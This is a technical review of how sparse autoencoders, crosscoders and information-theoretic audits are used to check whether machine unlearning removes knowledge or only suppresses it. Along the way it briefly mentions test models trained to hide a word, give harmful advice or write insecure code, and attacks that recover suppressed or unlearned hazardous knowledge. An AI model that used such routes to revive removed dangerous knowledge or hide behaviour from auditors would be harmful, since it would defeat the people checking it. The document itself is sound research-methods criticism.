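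They detected this with what they call the swap readout, which puts the same student's activation into both student inputs. In a crosscoder for just two models, the equivalent would be

z_old = σ((W_old + W_new) h_old + b)

z_new = σ((W_old + W_new) h_new + b)

Comparing the two results shows, for each token, whether a feature is active in both models, in neither, or in only one. Using each student's own input and leaving the other empty was unreliable because the two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. Training had therefore determined the sum of the two encoder matrices but left their difference close to its random starting value.

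With the swap readout, Yu and colleagues found that the student lost no feature that was active at least ten times before training, and over 98% of the frequently used features changed their rate of activity by less than 20%. They did not test the method on unlearning. After RMU, activations on the forget set may differ by far more than 12%, so a researcher would first have to check that the crosscoder still reconstructs each model well from the swapped inputs.

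### When a shared feature looks specific to one model

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each token and feature, the penalty is

λ z_j (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that adding the two norms separately encourages features that belong to only one model. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the original model's activation and 0.3 to the unlearned model's, and the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as a and b. With λ = 0.6, the loss is

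(1 − a)² + (0.3 − b)² + 0.6(a + b)

The minimum is at a = 0.7 and b = 0. The relative decoder norm R is then 1, so the feature looks entirely lost, although the unlearned model has kept 30% of it. Without the penalty, R would be 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77. A penalty on the combined length √(a² + b²) would also give 0.77, because it would shrink both contributions in the same proportion.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models use appears as two features, one for each model. If a shared feature has a norm of 1 in each model, its penalty is 2λz. Two one-sided copies that are always active together have a penalty of λz each, so the total is the same and the penalty does not favor merging them. Someone who looked only at the copy for the original model would conclude that unlearning had removed the concept. Minder and colleagues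 found pairs of one-sided features with identical directions in a real crosscoder.

To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling, which fits how strongly each model uses a feature. It takes the feature's strengths z_j(t) and its direction d_j in the model where it seems to belong, and finds the number β that minimises

Σ_t ‖y(t) − β z_j(t) d_j‖²

The target y(t) is either a model's reconstruction error or its reconstructed activation on token t. Suppose d_j has length 1, the feature's strengths on two tokens are 2 and 1, and the other model's error has components of 0.6 and 0.3 along d_j. The best β is then (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / (2² + 1²) = 0.3.

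Minder and colleagues fit β for both models and divide one by the other. If the feature is absent from a model, the ratio for the errors should be close to zero. A higher ratio suggests complete shrinkage, because part of the feature's signal is in the error. A high ratio for the reconstructions means other features now carry the signal, as in latent decoupling.

Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original penalty, 3,176 of the crosscoder's features appeared to be specific to the chat model, but latent scaling showed that most were not. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a whole batch of texts. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction, and it discourages duplicate features because two copies of a concept take up two places among the features kept instead of one.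 Most of the chat-specific features in this crosscoder passed the latent scaling check.

They also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked as more chat-specific by decoder norm reduced this difference by 50% over nine tokens near the start of a reply, while the lower-ranked half reduced it by only 6%. With the original penalty, the lower-ranked half did slightly better than the higher-ranked one. A relative norm from a crosscoder trained with that penalty is therefore poor evidence that a feature is chat-specific, unless latent scaling supports it.

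BatchTopK has the opposite bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that reconstructing two models together favours shared features. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which different companies had trained separately. Even so, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89. To counter this bias, they reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, this found more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms.

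The evidence has a further gap for unlearning, because the suppressed features are specific to the original model, whereas Minder and colleagues mostly examined features specific to the changed one. The mathematics is the same for both models, so latent scaling should work in either direction. But Minder and colleagues tested influence on the output for features that a model gained in training, and the same rankings may not hold for features it lost.

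### MNEME: looking for unintended forgetting

*Reviving Your MNEME* applied crosscoders to unlearning. Its method, MNEME, is meant to find side effects without access to the forget set or any other data used to change the model. This would help if a company published an unlearned model but kept its forget set private, or if an auditor didn't know which subjects to test.

In the paper, RMU lowered the WMDP scores of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B to about 30% and left a general score of 52%. For each model, the paper trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 of the original and unlearned versions, using about 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The crosscoders had roughly 98,000 to 120,000 features, enough to split a broad feature such as "statistics" into narrower ones such as "statistical significance".

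MNEME then sorted the features by decoder norm into those specific to the original model, those specific to the unlearned model, and those shared by both. MNEME also includes latent scaling, but the paper did not use it here because the norms already separated the groups clearly. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a language model reduced the descriptions to categories of one or two words. The paper then compared these categories, made without consulting MMLU's list of subjects, with the MMLU subjects on which the models had got worse.

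| Model | Accuracy of MNEME (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 96 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 98 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92 | 47 |

GPT-4o also did much worse than MNEME when asked to guess which subjects were affected, based on how related they seemed to the unlearned material. The abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 95%", which does not match these results. It also states that retraining can partly reverse the side effects, but the paper reports no experiment on this.

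The results suggest that general text can reveal damage well beyond the intended target. RMU can weaken features that are active on chemistry even if its forget set contains no chemistry questions. A benchmark can find such damage only in the subjects it covers, while a crosscoder can flag any subject that appears often enough in its training text. The paper could check these flags only against MMLU, so their accuracy for subjects without a benchmark is unknown.

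The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Random yes-or-no guesses are right about half the time however many subjects were damaged, so we can't infer much about the task's difficulty from a baseline of 47%. If 50 of MMLU's 57 subjects had got worse, a method that labelled all 57 as damaged would be 88% accurate. Comparing the results with that method's would show how much the features contributed.

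Another experiment in the same paper gives more detail but raises similar doubts. It tested MNEME on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code and compared the features with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MNEME's accuracy was 92.2%, but its recall, the share of damaged areas it found, was only 63.0%. Random choice had a precision of 100%, meaning that every area it named had got worse. That would normally happen only if all the areas compared had got worse, but then MNEME's precision should also be 100%, and the paper reports 91.5%.

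MNEME could identify the damaged subjects correctly even if its features don't contain the lost knowledge. Passages in the Pile that resemble the forget set probably trigger RMU's scrambling. Features that are active on those passages then lose norm, and MMLU questions on those subjects become harder. The weakened features would match the drop in scores even if they only recognise the topic. *Reviving Your MNEME* calls its evidence correlational and says that linking a side effect to a particular intervention requires controlled experiments. An auditor could start by comparing an unlearned model with one fine-tuned for equally long on harmless text, to see which features weaken in both.

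The paper also passed the fine-tuning data through a crosscoder and compared the most active features with those MNEME had identified. A language model rated the semantic overlap above 90% for only 40% of the features. The same kind of model had written the feature descriptions, so labelling errors could affect both sides of the comparison. Some mismatch is expected even with accurate labels, because a side effect can involve a subject that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

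Narrow subjects are a particular difficulty. If virology made up one token in 100,000, a sample of 200 million tokens would contain only 2,000 virology tokens. The paper acknowledges that general text may miss rare or specialised knowledge and suggests including more text on the subject, but the auditor would already have to suspect that subject.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow edits

A narrow edit may change activations only slightly, so learning the change barely lowers an ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction error, as with the low-energy concepts described earlier. Suppose the activation on some token is (10, 0) before the edit and (10, 0.5) after it. A dictionary that reconstructs the 10 in both models but not the 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25, while the squared lengths of the two activations add up to about 200.

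Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ z_j (d_j,new − d_j,old)‖²

In the example, the large shared part cancels and the difference is (0, 0.5), so a dictionary that ignored the edit would explain none of it. The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary that the method reserves for differences, so shared features cannot account for them. The training data also includes replies that each model generated to general prompts. Both models process these replies, which focuses training on texts where the edit affects behaviour.

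Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known, narrow changes. Some of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, one had to hide the word "gold" in a guessing game, and others gave harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme relative norms and added or subtracted their directions while the model wrote. At least one feature affected the learned behaviour in all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in at most five.

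As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The reserved features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not falsely indicate a difference. This is an easy test because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different samples of harmless text would better measure how often the method flags meaningless changes as important.

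The method looks promising for narrow unlearning, but Kassem and colleagues tested it only on ten models that had learned something, not on models that had been made to forget. They also included the fine-tuning data by default when it was available, although leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Detecting unlearning by a method such as RMU may require less sensitivity anyway, because RMU drastically changes the activations on its forget set.

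Kassem and colleagues also studied a model that had learned from invented documents that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. Adding the feature they had found for this change made the original model endorse the claim too. The original model could evidently respond to the feature's direction, even though it didn't normally use it. An unlearned model might likewise still respond to a feature whose relative norm assigns it to the original model.

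### A student project on erased images

One can also train a new autoencoder on the unlearned model alone and look for traces of the erased concept. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a student project hosted by the University of Toronto, Ellement did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A fine-tuning method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) removed "Van Gogh" from one copy and "cat" from another. Ellement then trained an autoencoder on one layer of each copy.

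To represent a concept, Ellement averaged the feature strengths over many prompts about it and subtracted the average for unrelated prompts. The cosine between two of these representations is 1 when they point in the same direction. After "cat" was erased, the cosine rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for cats and dogs, from 0.93 to 0.97 for cats and tigers, and from 0.59 to 0.87 for dogs and animals in general. All eight pairs compared moved closer together, which Ellement interprets as separate animals merging into a general idea of an animal. After "Van Gogh" was erased, the cosine between Van Gogh and art in general was 0.99, but there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

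The animal figures have no proper baseline either. The "before" figures come from the autoencoder trained on the copy without Van Gogh, so the comparison is between two separately trained dictionaries as well as two models. When Ellement passed the generator's activations through an autoencoder, a prompt for a dog produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. A dictionary that represents animals this crudely could make them look alike even if the generator still distinguished them. Ellement describes the work as an initial case study and did not test whether the erased concepts could be recovered. Training several autoencoders on the untouched generator would show how much the cosines vary without any unlearning.

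Separately trained dictionaries also have no common numbering, so feature 500 in one need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. Ellement avoided this problem by comparing concepts within each dictionary. *Suppression or Deletion* used a matching algorithm to pair the features of the original and unlearned models in its restoration tests on image classifiers.

### Lost, less used or turned

The next table applies the measurements to one invented feature. In the original model, the feature has the direction (1, 0) and the same strength on 100 tokens. The table assumes that no other feature interferes and that the crosscoder fits both models perfectly, except that it has only one strength per token.

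| Change after unlearning | Strength in the original dictionary | Relative decoder norm | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the contribution on every token | 25% on all 100 tokens | 0.8 | 1 |
| The full contribution on 25 tokens, none on the others | 100% on 25 tokens, 0% on 75 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The full contribution, but along (0.6, 0.8) | 60% on all 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.6 |

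In the last row, a researcher would report a weaker feature using only the original dictionary, or no change using only the relative norm. Those two measurements and the cosine together show that the direction has turned. Whether the model can still use the concept depends on whether its later layers respond to the new direction.

In the middle row, the model uses the concept less often. The 25 remaining tokens may all come from one kind of text, such as everyday questions about health, so a researcher should check which uses remain. The top row fits a loss of knowledge best, but it would look the same if unlearning had only weakened a signal that identifies the topic. To claim that knowledge was lost, the researcher would also have to show that the model can no longer answer when questions are reworded or translated, and that no other feature now carries the signal.

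All these comparisons use the original model as the reference, although the ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that retraining after deleting even a very small share of the data can produce qualitatively different features, including some that the original model never had. The paper therefore counts missing features separately from extraneous ones. Across eight unlearning methods, models that did well on standard measures often failed to match the retrained model's features. If the retrained model is the reference, a weakened feature is damage only if that model would have kept it. A crosscoder trained on the original and unlearned models cannot show whether it would.

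## Has the knowledge been removed, or only kept from the output?

Clamping a feature doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains the knowledge however low its test score falls. Experiments can therefore show only how well the clamp hides the knowledge.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a method such as CRISP, which trains a model until the listed features are weak on the forget set, could in principle remove knowledge. Finding that those features are still weak when forget-set texts are run through the trained model doesn't show that it has, because training lowered those same activations, and they will be low whether or not the knowledge is gone. Suppose the activation on a virology text is (4, 3), later layers can recover the same fact from either number, and the listed feature depends only on the first. Training that changes the activation to (0, 3) brings the feature to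 zero, but later layers can still recover the fact from the second number.

The encoder can also miss a weak signal along the feature's own direction. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models generate text, used some JumpReLU autoencoders, which set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, training the model to forget can reduce the strength to 0.4 and no further. The feature's measured strength is then zero, but a later layer may still respond to the 0.4.

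If the listed features are still strong, the method has not worked even by its own measure. If they are weak, that does not show that the knowledge is gone, so the researcher needs evidence that was not used in training, such as features from a second dictionary, activations at other layers, or written answers to new questions.

A suppressed answer may be recoverable even while the clamp stays on. In June 2026, researchers reported that they could nearly always restore answers suppressed by clamping without changing the clamped features' values. In a related test on refusals, they traced the information mainly to the reconstruction error.

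No intervention on features can change that error. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures fidelity as 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖ and treats it as a bound on what an analysis of features can establish. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was 5.48 long and the error 0.22, so the fidelity is about 96%. But the error's length is a poor guide to its importance, because the missing 4% might contain nothing that the model uses or the signal that decides the answer.

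### One French feature

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) tested how well Gemma 3 could still produce, understand and translate a language after researchers suppressed features specific to it. Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's French writing but left its understanding of French and its MMLU performance intact. The abstract gives no scores, so "intact" may include a small loss.

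Like any ablation, this one could not have shown that Gemma had forgotten French. It did show that the model understood French while the feature was off, so the feature is evidently needed for writing French but not for understanding it. By contrast, when Farrell and colleagues set feature 9163 to zero, the answer did not noticeably change.

Earlier work interpreted similar experiments differently. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating the two features most specific to a language at a given layer raised the model's prediction loss far more on texts in that language than on other texts. It concludes that such ablations can remove one language's capabilities and spare the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same pattern for perplexity, another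 way of expressing prediction loss.

A model's loss on French text can rise even if it understands French as well as before. Suppose that at some point in a French sentence the model gives French words a total probability of 0.9, and 40% of that goes to the correct word. The correct word has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02. After the ablation, the model gives most of the probability to English words and only 0.1 to French words. If each French word keeps its share of the French total, the model ranks the French words exactly as before, but the correct word's probability falls to 0.04 and the loss more than triples to 3.22. Prediction loss therefore can't distinguish a model that has lost French from one that has only become less likely to write it, which is why the Gemma 3 study's separate test of comprehension matters.

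Languages may be an especially easy case for this kind of split. A multilingual model's output depends on a choice of language as well as a meaning, and a feature could affect only the language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found most language-specific features in the middle to late layers, while most unlearning experiments clamp features in early or middle layers. The French result therefore doesn't establish that a virology clamp works the same way, but it does suggest a test. A researcher could ask the clamped model to spot errors in a harmless text about viruses, or to summarise it, and compare the results with what the model writes on the subject without the text.

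### Putting the bird features back

A method that changes the weights may actually remove knowledge, and in *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to test for this with features. They started with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled pictures. The classifier divides a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They fine-tuned one copy on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include birds, and another on ImageNette, whose ten classes include gas pumps. They then used 12 unlearning methods to make the models forget birds or gas pumps.

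To find the features for a class, they recorded which features were active on each patch and discarded those that were always or never active. They scored the rest by F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = share of the feature's active patches that come from the class

recall = share of the class's patches on which the feature is active

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

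Suppose there are 1,000 bird patches. One feature is active on 800 of them and on 200 patches from other pictures, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Another is active on 100 bird patches, perhaps those with beaks, and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. F1 therefore favours features that mark the whole class. Jang and colleagues kept the top 20 features for birds and the top 40 for gas pumps. According to the code repository for *Suppression or Deletion*, the dictionary has 768 entries, as many as the activation has dimensions, so its features may be broader than those in the much larger dictionaries used for language models.

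Unlearning might change what each feature represents, so they also paired the features of the original and unlearned models with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total match. They then ran each picture through both models, moved the unlearned model's class features towards their original values, decoded the result, and passed it through the unlearned model's remaining layers. If the model recognised the class again, they counted the knowledge as suppressed. They used "deletion" only for a class whose representation was gone from every layer.

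The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for seven of the methods. For gas pumps, all seven had lowered accuracy to below 1% before the restoration.

| Method | Birds, after unlearning (%) | Birds, restored at layer 8 (%) | Birds, layer 9 (%) | Birds, layer 10 (%) | Gas pumps, layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
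| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Retraining without the class | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods only suppress what they target. They find that EU-K, which resets layers and retrains them, deletes it effectively. For privacy-critical applications, they recommend inspecting a model's internals as well as its output.

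After SCRUB, restoration brought accuracy on gas pumps to 0.3% at layer 8, 0.5% at layer 9 and 95.9% at layer 10. Jang and colleagues take such patterns as a sign of where the class information is concentrated. But a change at layer 10 passes through fewer layers before the output, so it might work better even if the information were spread evenly across layers.

### A strength of 21

The step that moves a feature towards its original value uses the formula

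new strength = current strength + α · (original strength − current strength)

Setting α = 1 restores a feature's original strength exactly, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If unlearning reduced a feature's strength from 3 to 1, the formula sets it to 1 + 10 · 2 = 21, seven times the original. If unlearning raised it from 1 to 3, the formula sets it to 3 − 10 · 2 = −17. The experiment therefore pushes features far past their original strengths rather than restoring them, and it may take the activations outside their normal range, as ablation did in the image generators described earlier.

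The source of the push is a more serious problem than its size, because the push adds information from the original model. Suppose layer 9 of an unlearned model no longer responds to birds. The current strength is 0 and the original strength is 3, so the formula supplies 30. If the later layers still turn that signal into the answer "bird", accuracy rises to 100% and the test classifies the knowledge as suppressed, although layer 9 had lost the class completely. Lowering α to 1 would make the push more realistic, but the information that the picture contains a bird would still come from the original model.

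High restored accuracy is therefore good evidence that the later layers can still respond to the class features. That ability is part of what the original model learned, and random relabelling seems to have left it in place. But the result doesn't show that the relabelled model still produces its own bird signal when it is given an image of a bird.

In some rows of the table, the intervention reduced bird accuracy, from 9.5% to 0.5% for Bad-T at layer 8, and from 12.2% to 0.1% for CF-K. If the formula only restored a missing bird signal, accuracy should not have fallen. The cause could be the oversized strengths, or the decoding step if it discards the reconstruction error.

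Jang and colleagues report one control, in which they ablated the selected features in the original models. Accuracy fell by 95 to 99 points on birds and by 83 to 99 points on gas pumps, depending on the layer, and changed by less than one point on the other classes. The features therefore matter only for their own class. But the disputed inference is about the unlearned models, which this control did not test. The paper has no results for an equally large push along random features, for another class's features, or for α = 1. The example command in the *Suppression or Deletion* repository includes multipliers of 1, 5 and 10, so the α = 1 comparison would take little effort.

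The procedure doesn't check for false alarms either, because it alters only pictures of the forgotten class. A researcher could test for them by adding bird features to pictures of trucks. If the unlearned model then classified the trucks as birds, adding the features would be enough to produce that answer, and restored accuracy would be very little evidence of how the model processes pictures of actual birds.

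### When a result of zero proves nothing

The formula uses the difference between original and current strengths, so it can't detect information in a layer that unlearning never touched. Suppose someone changes only the classifier's last layer so that it never answers "bird". At layer 9 the original and current strengths are equal, say 3 and 3, so the new strength is 3 + 10 · 0 = 3. Accuracy stays at zero, and the test result indicates deletion even though this is the most superficial kind of unlearning and layer 9 still contains everything it did before.

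*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposed EU-K and CF-K as baselines that change only the last k layers of a network. EU-K retrains those layers from scratch on the retain set, while CF-K fine-tunes them. Jang and colleagues don't state their value of k. If it was small enough to leave layers 8 to 10 frozen, the formula added nothing for those layers. EU-K's row of zeros would then be what one would expect from a model that had kept all its bird features.

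With a larger k, EU-K would have reset some or all of the inspected layers, and the zeros would be stronger evidence of removal. Even then, they could mean either that the new layers have no representation of birds or that these layers represent birds along directions that the old dictionary doesn't contain and that the rest of the network no longer uses as it did before. Reporting k and the feature strengths before the push would show which results the formula could have changed.

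### Why does retraining fail the test?

Retraining, supposedly the ideal, looks like one of the failures here. Jang and colleagues took the checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on the nine classes other than birds. The resulting model classified no birds correctly, but after the intervention it classified more than 95% of them correctly. They attribute this to pretraining, which gave the model robust features that fine-tuning without birds did not erase.

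That is plausible, because a large general collection of pictures probably includes many birds. But it doesn't explain how the model connects those features with the "bird" output, since its fine-tuning included no picture for which that was the correct answer. Fine-tuning trains the other nine outputs to respond to their own classes, so a very large push along directions that match none of those classes might leave "bird" with the highest score. Pushing the retrained model along random directions would test this.

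If the pretraining explanation is right, whether retraining has failed depends on the request. If someone asks a company to delete their bird photographs from the fine-tuning data, retraining without those photographs is enough. But someone who wants the model to have no concept of a bird would also need it to be pretrained without birds. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) explicitly adopts this second goal. It extends unlearning to feature-level knowledge and proposes a separate score, Knowledge Retention, to measure it.

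*Suppression or Deletion* can't separate these two goals, because every model in it started from the same pretrained checkpoint. It lacks a comparison with a network trained from random weights on data without any birds. If the push produced the answer "bird" in that network too, the test would be detecting something other than retained knowledge.

### An audit without features

A researcher can also look for retained information without a dictionary, by asking how much the activations of the two models have in common. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, give each text a label Y, which is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. B is the original model's activation on the text and U the unlearned model's. The mutual information I(Y; B) is the number of bits by which seeing B reduces one's uncertainty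 about the label. Goel and colleagues split it, and the corresponding quantity for U, as follows:

I(Y; B) = unique information in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = unique information in U + shared information

The information unique to B is the unlearned knowledge, which the original model had and the unlearned model lacks. The shared information is the residual knowledge. Other information may appear only when one looks at B and U together, but the audit doesn't use it.

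Suppose a dataset has 100 biographies and 100 book reviews, with half of each in the forget set. The label Y, which marks whether a text is in the forget set, has one bit of uncertainty. If the original model's activations B identify both the kind of text and its label, then I(Y; B) = 1 bit. After unlearning, the activations U still identify the label of each biography but are the same for every review. This leaves no uncertainty about the label for half of the texts and a full bit for the other half, so I(Y; U) = 0.5 bits. B also contained all of this information, so the residual knowledge is 0.5 bits and the unlearned knowledge is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

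In a real model nobody knows these quantities, so Goel and colleagues estimate them with two simple classifiers. One predicts the label from B and the other from U, and training pushes both to make the same prediction on every text. The residual knowledge is the uncertainty of the label minus the classifiers' average prediction loss, in bits. In the example, both classifiers can predict the labels of biographies with certainty, so their loss is 0. On reviews, U contains no information about the label, and because the two predictions have to match, neither classifier can do better than 50–50, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The average loss is 0.5, and the residual knowledge is again 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

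Goel and colleagues applied the audit to the last layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the results for Llama on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. Forget Quality measures how closely a model's output matches that of a model trained only on the retain set. Gradient ascent is the reversed training mentioned earlier, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO use preference training to steer the model away from the answers it should forget. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

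| Method | Forget Quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | not given |

RMU left the least residual knowledge in all three model families, and gradient ascent left the most. Ranking the methods by Forget Quality, the output score, can give a different order. On Gemma, NPO scored higher than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left more than three times as much residual knowledge (0.23 bits against 0.07).

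The exact values are somewhat uncertain. By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for every method. In the table, the sum ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This 0.26-bit gap is three times RMU's residual knowledge, so at least one of the two estimates must be quite inaccurate for some methods. The ranking is probably more reliable, because it was much the same on smaller models and on MUSE, a second benchmark that uses news articles and material about Harry Potter.

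The estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound, because a better classifier might find more. Goel and colleagues consider this an advantage in an audit, since a high value is enough to fail a model. However, a low value doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed. RMU's 0.08 bits come from linear classifiers on the last layer, and RMU's scrambling may defeat these, as it may have defeated the probes Li and colleagues trained. When Goel and colleagues trained separate probes on every layer of Llama, they could still predict forget-set membership after all the major methods they tried.

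They support the probe results with Fano's inequality, which normally sets a minimum error rate for a classifier when its input carries little information about the label. Their version is

error rate ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − log 2) / log 2

where H(Y) is the uncertainty of the label and Z the activation. A label with only two values has an uncertainty of at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality rules nothing out. The argument survives without it, because no probe can reliably predict the label of new texts from activations that carry no information about it.

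The audit measured only 0.002 bits in the retrained model, whereas the bird test restored retrained models almost completely. One likely reason is that TOFU's authors are invented, so a language model can't have learned about them in pretraining, while an image classifier could already have learned about birds. The audit also reads the second model's own activations without adding anything from the first. The retrained model is therefore a useful control here. The authors' names alone might have let a classifier separate the two sets in any model, but the near-zero value suggests that they didn't.

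However, the label records only whether a text belongs to the forget set. A model could recognise that a question concerns one of the forgotten authors but be unable to name any of that author's books. Its measured residual knowledge would then be high even though the facts were gone. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only membership and leave specific sensitive attributes to future work. An audit could test recall more directly by using a label such as the author's place of birth and checking whether the activations still predict it.

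Still, some evidence links the measure to real weaknesses. Goel and colleagues compared residual knowledge with the success of two known attacks that recover forgotten information. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for the first attack and 0.45 to 0.56 for the second. A standard membership test, which uses a model's output to infer whether a text was in its training data, had lower correlations with the two attacks, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively.

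They also turned the classifiers into a filter that decides when the unlearned model should decline to answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "forget set", the risk score is

risk = ½ (p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

For a question about one author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85. Their mean gave a risk of 0.885 · 0.93 = 0.82, so the model would decline to answer. For another author, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.17, and the risk was only 0.56 · 0.22 = 0.12 because the unlearned model no longer showed what the original one had. On the Llama model trained with RMU, the filter raised Forget Quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general performance from 0.51 to 0.49. The improvement came entirely from answers the model no longer gives. The filter left the model's weights, activations and 0.08 bits of residual knowledge unchanged.

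## What are the uses and dangers of recording which features were suppressed?

Suppose a company makes a model forget some subject and keeps a record of the features it suppressed. For each feature, the record lists the label, the dictionary it came from, the rule that selected it, and how strongly it activated on a fixed set of texts before and after the change. Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that no commercial product explicitly offered unlearning, so there is little practice to learn from. Many of the arguments for and against keeping such a record are therefore untested by experiment.

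### A developer looking for missed topics and damage

A developer deciding whether to release an unlearned model or train it again can compare the features selected before training with those that weakened during it. Suppose 34 of the 40 selected features are now much weaker, and 25 unselected features have weakened too. The other six selected features may point to topics that the training missed, and the 25 to accidental damage. If several of the 25 have labels about vaccines or food hygiene, those are the subjects to test next. A feature can weaken without changing any answer, so the decision to release should depend on tests in which both versions of the model write answers on these subjects.

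Some of the damage may affect safety. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) warns that a model that doesn't understand security vulnerabilities in detail may fail to recognise and avoid them in new contexts. A developer who sees many security features on the list should therefore check whether the model still notices flaws in ordinary code.

A record would also be useful when a developer handles a series of unlearning requests. Ren and colleagues calculate that a model losing 3% of its usefulness with each request would lose about 45% after 20 requests. An average score might not show the early part of such a decline. If a feature for medical biographies fell to 90%, 80% and then 70% of its original strength over three requests, the developer would know to check how well the model still handles medical biographies. The comparison would need the same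 texts and dictionary each time, and it would become less reliable as the model changed.

The record is much weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model might rebuild a forgotten capability from harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep. In such a model, all 40 selected features could be weak, and the features for the harmless knowledge would rightly be missing from the list. Specialists would have to test the model on whole tasks to find out whether the capability is gone.

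### An auditor checking a claim

When a company says its model no longer has some knowledge, an outside auditor can use the record to check whether the listed features are now weak. The auditor has to check the model that the company runs, not an earlier version, because quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, may undo some of the unlearning, as Ren and colleagues note.

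The auditor shouldn't rely on a list of suppressed features that the company prepared on its own. A company could try three dictionaries and submit the list that looked cleanest, without making up any numbers. The two would do better to agree on the dictionary, the texts and the selection rule beforehand, and to let the auditor repeat the selection with a second dictionary. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the list, such as the model's answers to reworded questions.

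Goel and colleagues describe levels of assurance that a model has forgotten something. Checking whether the model still produces the content gives the least assurance, and inspecting its internals gives more. They liken the first to attacking a program from outside and the second to reading its source code. The comparison suits their own audit better than it suits a feature list. Source code contains the instructions that the computer will carry out, while a feature list contains short descriptions, mostly written by a language model, of directions that a second network has found.

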